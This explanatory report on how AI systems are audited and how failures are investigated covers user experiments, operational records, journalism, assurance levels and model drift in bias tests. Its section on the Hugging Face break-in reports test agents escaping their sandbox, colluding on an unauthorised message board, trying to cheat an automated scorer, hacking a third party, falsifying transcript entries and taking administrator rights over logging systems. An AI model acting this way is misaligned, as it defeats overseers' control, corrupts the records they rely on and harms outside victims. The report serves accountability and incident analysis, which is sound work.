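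In hiring, a capability test might measure how accurately a model summarises careers. A study of human interaction would measure whether recruiters notice the mistakes. A systemic study might examine whether the same people are rejected everywhere because many employers rent tools built on one model. Weidinger and colleagues don't rank these three levels or require evaluators to take them in order.

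An evaluator who ignores the user's circumstances can misjudge even a single reply. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions about health and money based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a given profile.

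The answers were identical in both conditions, but for highly vulnerable users the average score fell from about 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge saw the profile. For users with low vulnerability, the average stayed at 5 or rose towards 6. In a further experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question, so that the models could adapt their advice. Scores for the most vulnerable users rose to almost 4, which still left a gap of about one point.

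The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts. The professionals had also described the risks of unsafe advice to each client before filling in the profile, which made low scores more likely. Because the clients were fictional, the experiment shows what an evaluator needs to know about users but not what happens to real people who take the advice.

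Developers report little about the social effects of their models. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored the level of detail from 0 (nothing) to 3 (a full account) on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Only about 8% of the developers' reports covered the labour of data workers and content moderators, which outsiders can hardly study without the company's help.

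The comparison is somewhat biased toward the outsiders, because the researchers found many of the outsiders' papers by searching for work on each topic. The scores also measure detail rather than quality. But ten interviews with developers support the general pattern. One developer said that evaluations often ran only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

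Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as changes in trust or inequality. Their survey therefore mostly covers the capability level and cannot show how often anyone studies the other two levels.

### Experiments on users

*Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "sociotechnical audit" for a study that combines an audit of an algorithm with an experiment on its users. The auditor changes what users see and measures how they respond. A sociotechnical investigation is broader and may involve no experiment.

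They tried the method on targeted advertising, with 244 paid participants who installed a browser extension. For a week the extension recorded the adverts each person received. They then paired participants at random, and for another week the extension replaced each person's adverts with those meant for their partner. People responded better to their own adverts on every measure, including interest, clicks and recognition. But after a week of seeing their partner's adverts, they responded better to them than they had before.

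Lam and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure may explain much of targeting's success. The results better support the weaker claim that familiarity helps, since the targeted adverts were still ahead at the end. An audit of the algorithm alone could have shown who received which adverts, but not how people would respond to different ones.

To apply the method to hiring, an investigator could give recruiters fictional applications and randomly vary the score beside each one. If recruiters would interview 60% of applicants when the score is 80, and 35% of the same applicants when it is 50, the higher score raises the interview rate by 25 percentage points. Recruiters who know they are in an experiment may read applications more carefully than usual, so the score could have a larger effect in their normal work.

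Using real applicants would be harder to justify, because some would lose a chance at a job for the sake of the study. Lam and colleagues point out that journalists who investigated bail software could not have asked judges to use different algorithms to rule on real defendants.

### Interviews and observation

Interviews show how people understand a tool and what they say they do with it, while observation shows what they do when someone is watching. A recruiter may sincerely say that she reads every application, but an investigator who sits beside her for a morning may see her open only the top 20.

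*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) notes that software can search policies and logs for the formal rules, but that investigators usually have to talk to people to learn about incentives, informal workarounds and time pressure. A dozen interviews can reveal that a workaround exists and why staff use it, but not how common it is.

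The findings also depend on who is interviewed. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes a study commissioned by ShotSpotter, a company whose street microphones alert police to sounds like gunfire. Police interviewed for the study generally said they thought the system was accurate and useful. Their opinions are poor evidence of its accuracy, and the study left out the residents who live near the microphones.

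### Operational records

Investigators can use an organisation's own records to find out what happened to thousands of people. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, covering September 2017 to September 2022. Each record paired one candidate with one vacancy. The agency's analysts searched for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform whose vendor did not disclose how the platform matched or ranked them. The paper does not report that a language model was involved, so its lessons for language model audits concern the method.

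Galdón-Clavell followed the process through seven stages. An employer sent a vacancy, the agency assigned an analyst, and the analyst chose search terms and ran the search. The platform returned profiles, the analyst drew up a shortlist, and the employer made the decision.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlisting rates looked less equal once the audit separated the types of job:

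| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The agency also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were on average €1,147 lower than those for men. Women were matched to lower-paid vacancies in 15 of 20 sectors, so their choice of sector does not fully explain the difference.

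Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Older people may not have registered, analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the dataset. Matched-pair tests of the platform would not have revealed their absence. The audit also found that analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded which filters or search terms they used. The agency did not systematically collect data on what happened after it sent a shortlist, which makes the reassuring figure for hires less reliable.

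Galdón-Clavell is only partly right to present the disparities as things that an audit of the model alone would miss. The hiring totals measure the result of the whole process, and the auditors could not test the platform's matching on its own. A purely statistical auditor could also have separated the results by salary. The missing age group and the unrecorded searches are better evidence for a wider inquiry, because the auditors found them by comparing the records with the city's workforce and mapping what staff did.

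The data cannot show what caused the gaps because they contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience. Gender is also missing from 24% of records. One person may appear in many records, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests. Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas, carried out the audit and could benefit from the continuous monitoring that the paper recommends.

### Donated conversations

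Transcripts of chatbot use record what the user and the model wrote, but often not what the user wanted or whether they got it. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that lets people donate a conversation, state its purpose, describe how it went and rate it from 1 to 5. In a two-week trial, 26 students submitted 206 reports about ChatGPT, and the researchers could analyse 194 of them.

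The average rating was 4.19, yet the researchers classed about 23% of the conversations as failures. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's rating or notes indicated that the goal had not been met. One student sent 16 follow-up messages in a conversation that looked like a success from the transcript alone. The student gave it a rating of 4 but noted that about 10% of the responses were inaccurate.

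Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single message. A company that treats long conversations as a sign of interest may therefore be counting people who are struggling. But difficult tasks probably need more messages and also fail more often, so the extra messages may not be the cause.

The students chose which conversations to submit, and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on, so the 23% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails students in general. Donations are better for discovering kinds of failure that are not visible in a transcript. A recruiter could also donate conversations about candidates, but these would contain the candidates' personal data, so the recruiter's consent would not be enough.

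### Public records and journalism

Investigators who have no agreement with an organisation can sometimes use freedom of information laws. *Holding the Power of Big Tech Accountable*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, recommends that reporters first request contracts, impact assessments and user manuals, which can reveal what to request next, and only later ask for data or source code.

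Public records can show how an agency uses a tool even when the vendor keeps its workings secret. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, in Broward County, Florida. Reporters compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with criminal records from the next two years. Among defendants with similar records and backgrounds, the software was almost twice as likely to wrongly class Black defendants as high risk. They also found errors in the imported criminal records and showed that judges interpreted the scores selectively. The developer replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure of fairness, but that objection did not address the findings about how the court used the tool.

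These laws usually don't cover private employers or their vendors, so reporters get training materials and guidelines from human sources, or collect a system's outputs from the people it affects. Bloomberg, for example, gathered data from Uber and Lyft drivers in New York City to document how the apps locked them out and restricted their pay.

Journalists are particularly good at finding people who had no way to object. GIJN describes an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, Wired and others into software that European welfare agencies used to detect fraud. Many claimants learned about the software only after it had upended their lives, and had little chance to appeal. Such cases prove that a harm occurred but not how often it occurs, because people with bad experiences are more likely to talk to a reporter. Reporters also face threats of lawsuits and sources bound by non-disclosure agreements.

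The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, counts journalists among third-party auditors, since they have no contract with the company they examine.

### Audits led by affected communities

In a community-led audit, the people affected by a system help decide what to investigate and what counts as harm. Early studies of racial discrimination often worked this way, but Vecchione and colleagues report that scholars think the field has since moved away from this approach.

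People who use or are affected by a system may notice problems that experts would not think to test for. After a viral post showed that Twitter's image-cropping software tended to cut out Black faces, ordinary users tried other pictures and found similar problems with images of elderly or disabled people and with Arabic script. But volunteers tend to share striking examples, so someone still has to measure how often the problem occurs.

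Communities can also change what an investigation asks. ShotSpotter had offered the American Civil Liberties Union a confidential review of its source code, without data. The organisation declined, partly because the code alone would not answer the question. In 2021, the MacArthur Justice Center took a community-centred approach and used police records to examine what followed the company's alerts. Over 21 months, 86% of police responses ended with no report of any crime.

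A critique commissioned by ShotSpotter pointed out that a gun may have been fired even if officers filed no report, so 86% is not the system's false alarm rate. But residents worried about excessive policing also want to know how often police come to their neighbourhood and find nothing to report, and the figure is a fairly good measure of that.

Participation in a community audit can be shallow. Ojewale and colleagues call their tool community-centred, and other groups can rewrite its questions, but in the trial the researchers chose the categories for analysis and the students supplied the data. Readers of any community audit should check who set the questions and who could act on the answers.

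### Objections

Critics can argue that the scope of an investigation is arbitrary. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a coin toss. An auditor can test whether the coin is fair or whether the person tossing it cheats, but cannot use a statistical test to determine whether anyone should decide the matter by tossing a coin.

They reply that technical auditors make contestable choices too. The academics who audited pymetrics, for example, did not examine whether its games were a reasonable way to judge applicants, and they left out combinations of attributes, such as race and gender together. The company still advertised that it had passed an independent audit. The example shows that narrow audits need scrutiny, but an investigator with strong views could still choose a boundary that guarantees a bad result. Publishing the boundary and the questions before collecting evidence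 would help.

The labour required is a more stubborn problem. Geiger and colleagues concede that repeating ProPublica's local investigation everywhere that courts use COMPAS would take a great deal of work. An employer with 30 offices may use one hiring tool in 30 different ways. Small studies are possible, as the trial with 26 students shows, but they seldom produce reliable rates. A sensible compromise is to run technical tests widely, since they take less work, and reserve full investigations for places where the stakes are high or the records look unusual.

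Local studies are also hard to compare. If investigators in Barcelona study shortlists and those in Madrid study appeals, nobody can tell which agency treats people better. Weidinger and colleagues want more standardised evaluation for this reason, but Galdón-Clavell wants regulators to avoid fixed procedures and let organisations justify their own methods. That would suit local conditions but make comparison harder. Investigators could all collect a few common measures, such as selection rates at every stage and the number of successful appeals, and add local questions.

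The last objection is that an investigation has no clear pass mark. Holmes and colleagues offer a partial answer, illustrated with a publicly owned rail operator that plans to use an AI screening tool with a chatbot. Staff and managers first say what worries them, for example whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and whether it shifts liability to frontline workers. The evaluators turn each worry into a defined concept, such as productivity or accountability, and list what they could observe. They also note which questions they can answer from the model's outputs and which require watching the tool in use.

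The example illustrates the process without testing it, and the process deliberately stops before anyone chooses final metrics, so someone still has to decide how much rework is too much. Geiger and colleagues would accept leaving some matters open because they see audits as a way to keep public debate going rather than end it. This makes sense for questions such as whether courts should use risk scores at all, but it is less helpful to a regulator who has to decide whether an employer broke a rule.

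Some findings can become rules, however. If an investigator finds that recruiters overturn rejections mostly for men, the employer can start recording every reversal. An auditor can then calculate the ratio each year and compare it with a threshold.

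## How are failures investigated after they happen?

An incident investigator starts from a harm that has occurred and works backwards to its causes, which may include a decision somebody made months earlier. A scheduled auditor, by contrast, chooses what to examine and can run new tests.

Suppose the screening tool in the hiring example rejects every applicant from one town over a weekend. An auditor who tests the tool on Monday may find nothing wrong, because the provider has already replaced the faulty version. An investigator needs to know which version ran on Saturday, what instructions the vendor gave it, what it received and returned, and whether anyone saw a warning. Running the same applications again may not reproduce the failure, since a model's output is partly random. If the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days and the first complaint arrives on day 45, investigators may never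 find the cause. Investigators therefore first need to preserve the records, which often belong to the company under investigation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to an isolated environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

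OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They agreed on seven questions with the company:

- Which models took part?
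- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI added the last question. It is a reasonable one, though the answer could shift some of the blame to the test's designers.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how an automated scorer would grade them, so that they could cheat on the test.

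The investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That sample was useful for studying the attackers but couldn't show what share of agents stayed out of the attack. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other auditors could use the same check when an auditee selects the evidence.

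METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it roughly $400,000 worth of free model use to analyse the data. OpenAI also raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute. Without that increase, they could not have analysed so much material in the time they had. A company that withholds no records could therefore still hamper an inquiry by keeping this limit low.

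OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. One noted redaction concerns how the company trained and used the main model in the attack. OpenAI also allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

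### What the inquiry could not establish

METR published its own proposal for such inquiries the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access METR wanted, which was much broader than the investigators received.

| What METR proposed | What happened in this inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | The investigators could not query the main model |
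| Read complete transcripts | They had most of the transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interview staff | They spoke with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | The origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned repairs address the causes | The repairs were out of scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not use it. Encryption may preserve the model as evidence, but nobody can test an explanation of its behaviour without running it again.

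The agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, or the company's own investigation.

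The records were not entirely reliable. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. Agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

The investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI analysts, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One analyst missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts often accepted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which could make its deception look more innocent. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators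 noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught them. Repeating the work with another developer's model would be a useful check, although OpenAI might not want to give its records to a rival.

These weaknesses have less effect on the finding that agents communicated and joined the attack, which is based on thousands of records and several kinds of data. Conclusions about the agents' motives are less certain because they depend more on passages that AI analysts selected and interpreted.

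Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers have reason to be more cautious about the report's tone and emphasis than about its main facts.

### Consent or compulsion?

The most damaging information about OpenAI's conduct came from the company's own report, published the same day as the inquiry's. In it, OpenAI admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) traces the missed chances back to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. The outside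 investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their task.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but said little about OpenAI's organisational failures. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that no independent institution would have discovered such incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Hugging Face found this intrusion itself, but the victim of an attack may not be able to tell whose agents were responsible.

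A coalition asked the Trump administration for an investigation with independent auditors, as MacKenzie describes in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Public Citizen's open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), called for a congressional inquiry. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, but Mission Local reported in September that they had had little success.

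Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI made the most specific proposal, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records, and its investigators can hire outside experts. The AI body would have similar powers to obtain documents and testimony, and could work with organisations such as METR. To protect developers, Arnold and Llerena would allow an investigation only after a clear trigger, limit it to the incident, protect some confidential information by law, and give one agency priority so that inquiries do not overlap.

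The US National Transportation Safety Board looks for the probable cause of an accident and makes safety recommendations, but it does not decide who is legally liable. US law bars people from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages. A similar rule for AI might make engineers more willing to speak openly, though it would not stop prosecutors or regulators from gathering their own evidence.

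Voluntary access has advantages too. OpenAI admitted the investigators while its own inquiry was under way, and they published within a month of the agreement. It eventually gave them more data than it had first provided, and they found its researchers forthcoming. A company facing a subpoena might let its lawyers answer every question and hand over only what the law requires. No American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to do the same work, according to Arnold and Llerena, so the realistic alternative in August may have been no outside inquiry.

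Investigating with the company's consent worked fairly well for learning what the agents had done, but badly for learning what managers knew and why they didn't act, because the company could exclude those questions. Investigators most need legal powers to get them answered. Such powers would also help preserve records, since outsiders cannot obtain a log that the company has already deleted.

### Why California did not require a report

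California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

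The statute covers four kinds of incident:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
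- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour

Nobody reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale from the attack, which rules out the first three. The fourth requires no harm and is the closest fit. KQED and Goyal and colleagues point out that the law excludes behaviour during evaluations, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, and this test measured hacking, so a lawyer could dispute whether the exclusion applies.

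In a summary of the inquiry, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, which makes the state's conclusion easier to defend. But the investigators published this finding on 26 August, more than a month after OpenAI disclosed the attack. This is a practical problem with the law, because a developer with a 15-day deadline may have to decide whether an incident is reportable before anyone has properly investigated it.

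The law's narrow scope was partly deliberate. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable up to a point, since an office that received reports of every minor fault would struggle to notice the serious ones. But a near miss can reveal a dangerous weakness before anyone gets hurt, and the law doesn't require companies to report most near misses.

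Even a reportable incident might stay out of public view. CalMatters (2025) notes that people cannot obtain the reports through public records requests. The legislature and the governor can see them, though possibly without details that companies call trade secrets. The emergency office will start publishing its own reports on such incidents in 2027.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Deadlines are shorter elsewhere, though a short deadline helps only if the incident meets the definition of a reportable one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours. The European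 Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI allows five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The lawsuit allows the state to demand internal documents and question staff under oath, so it may learn what managers knew in May and June, which the voluntary inquiry could not examine. The public may have to wait for a trial to see that evidence, and a settlement could keep much of it private.

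### Official inquiries into chatbots

Authorities with legal powers have already investigated chatbots.

In March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, payment details. Within two weeks, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. European data protection law allows authorities to issue such orders, demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about a month later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

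The full inquiry took much longer than the emergency order, which had changed the product within weeks. In December 2024, 21 months after the leak, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis, had not told people enough about this, and had failed to notify the authority of the leak. It also found the age checks inadequate. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026.

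The European Commission began investigating Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, after people used it around the beginning of 2026 to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The Commission first ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, then opened formal proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. The Act lets the Commission demand information, interview people, inspect premises, impose interim measures, and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

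The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok's features to the network. It can therefore investigate X's decisions, whereas OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded OpenAI's own. Opening proceedings does not establish that X broke the law, and the act sets no deadline for finishing them.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission began a broader study in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Section 6(b) of the commission's founding statute lets it compel such answers without first accusing a company of breaking the law. The commission can therefore compare companies before another injury occurs, but it would have to bring a separate case to penalise one of them.

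Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI responds that it has built strong protections for young users. The states can use the courts to obtain records of what the company knew, but they will also have to prove that it broke existing law, and showing that a chatbot gave a vulnerable teenager terrible advice would not be enough by itself.

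## How firm is an audit's conclusion, and how long does it stay true?

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion about a model even if one spent three weeks prompting it and the other spent a year inside the company. Accountants have standard ways of telling readers how much work supports a conclusion, and proposals for AI audits borrow from them.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

An audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance, while a less thorough check, called a review, gives limited assurance. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), separates the two levels by "engagement risk", the risk that the auditor draws the wrong conclusion when the information is materially misstated. This covers missed problems but not false alarms.

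For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make this risk acceptably low. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the result must still raise readers' confidence by more than a trivial amount. The definitions contain no percentages, so auditors must use their judgement. An auditor who cannot reach the agreed level of assurance may have to decline to give a conclusion, or withdraw.

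The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025) explains that the two grades also call for different wording. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives an opinion, for example that a hiring tool meets a stated standard in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor says only whether they found anything to suggest that the tool falls short. An auditor who had checked very little could truthfully report finding nothing, so readers also need to know what the auditor did.

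### Four levels for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues extended this idea to frontier developers with four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
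| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to the main systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box access to every model, and any process or employee, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
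| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise inspections by several independent teams | That nobody is using an evasion technique unknown to the experts who designed the checks | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

The most important boundary is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-2, an auditor can find careless work and policies that staff ignore, but is unlikely to find a training run that managers have hidden. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can, such as two governments checking an agreement between them.

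The levels do not grade the company's conduct, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because it matches the best practice of early 2026. They regard AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper two levels several million dollars a year.

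Brundage and colleagues gave three reasons why AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. First, an auditor would have to know that the company had left out nothing important, yet a dangerous act, such as an employee carrying a model's weights out on a USB stick, can leave little trace. Second, the conflict between access and secrecy is harder to resolve at these levels. Third, an employee can switch off a safeguard in a moment, so the auditor would need to detect changes almost as they happen. In January 2026, they thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

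Real audits may not fit into one level. METR's assessment of four companies in early 2026 had much of the breadth of an AAL-2 audit, but it covered only about a month and depended on the companies for much of its evidence. An auditor in that position could assign a separate level to each conclusion, which would be more informative than a single grade for the whole report.

### The same test a year later

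Even a thorough audit can go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated one audit over 13 months to see how much of the result still held.

Facchini gave each model the role of a venture capitalist and a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, along with the founder's name and university. The model had to answer whether it would invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's gender, origin (one of six groups) and university varied. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua represented an elite education, and the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology represented an ordinary one. Each combination of gender and origin had three names, and pairing every name with every university made 216 founders. Facchini submitted the pitch 25 times for each founder, for 5,400 calls per run.

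Facchini first ran the test on 14 September 2025, with models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. He repeated it exactly a year later, adding a model from Anthropic, and again on 18 and 19 October 2026 with six different pitches. The runs totalled 248,400 calls.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four original models still available to Facchini under its old name. It was a dated version, which customers can request so that the model stays the same. In 2025 it had offered elite founders €16,950 more on average, when the average investment was about €121,000. A year later the difference was €12,966.

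Facchini reports these gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37, about four fifths of its former size. The prompt files from the two dates were identical, so a change in the test cannot explain the drop.

Whether that drop is statistically significant depends on what counts as an independent observation. It is significant if each call counts separately. But the calls used only 36 names, and a model may treat some names unusually. In a stricter test that allows for this, the drop is not significant. The stricter test does show that the whole pattern of nine effects changed (*p* = 0.005). For example, founders with French names received more than white Americans in 2025 (*d* = 0.30), but this advantage was gone a year later.

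### What happened to the successors

The other three original models were no longer available. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used. Facchini therefore tested their developers' replacement models, and also compared GPT-4.1 with a newer OpenAI model.

| Developer | Older model | Elite premium | Successor | Elite premium |
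|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | €12,966 | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | €31,421 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | €75,055 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411 | €24,084 | Mistral Large 2512 | €19,691 |

Every successor model favoured elite founders, and in all four pairs the overall pattern of effects differed between the old model and the new one. The change in the elite premium is less certain, because only DeepSeek's is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day, but tested the models in each of the other pairs a year apart.

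The preference also took a different form in DeepSeek's successor. The older model funded elite founders about 7 percentage points more often than others, and the newer one about 33 points more often. But among the founders who received money, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who kept measuring only the amounts would have reported a large improvement, even though elite founders' advantage more than doubled.

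### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways in which an audited model can change. In **version drift**, the model behind a name stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by adjusting the hardware, a safety filter or a default setting. In **product drift**, the provider replaces or removes the model.

Providers' documents record both version drift and product drift. In July 2026, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service with the same weights and a new safety filter, which is version drift. In October, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is product drift. Google announced this in its changelog, but an employer still using the old name would not have learned of it from the model's responses.

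Facchini cannot tell which kind of drift affected GPT-4.1. In 2025 the test software did not save the model name returned with each response, so the evidence that GPT-4.1 answered comes from the code that requested it. According to OpenAI's documents, its infrastructure changes a few times a year in ways that can affect outputs, but the documents do not link any such change to these results.

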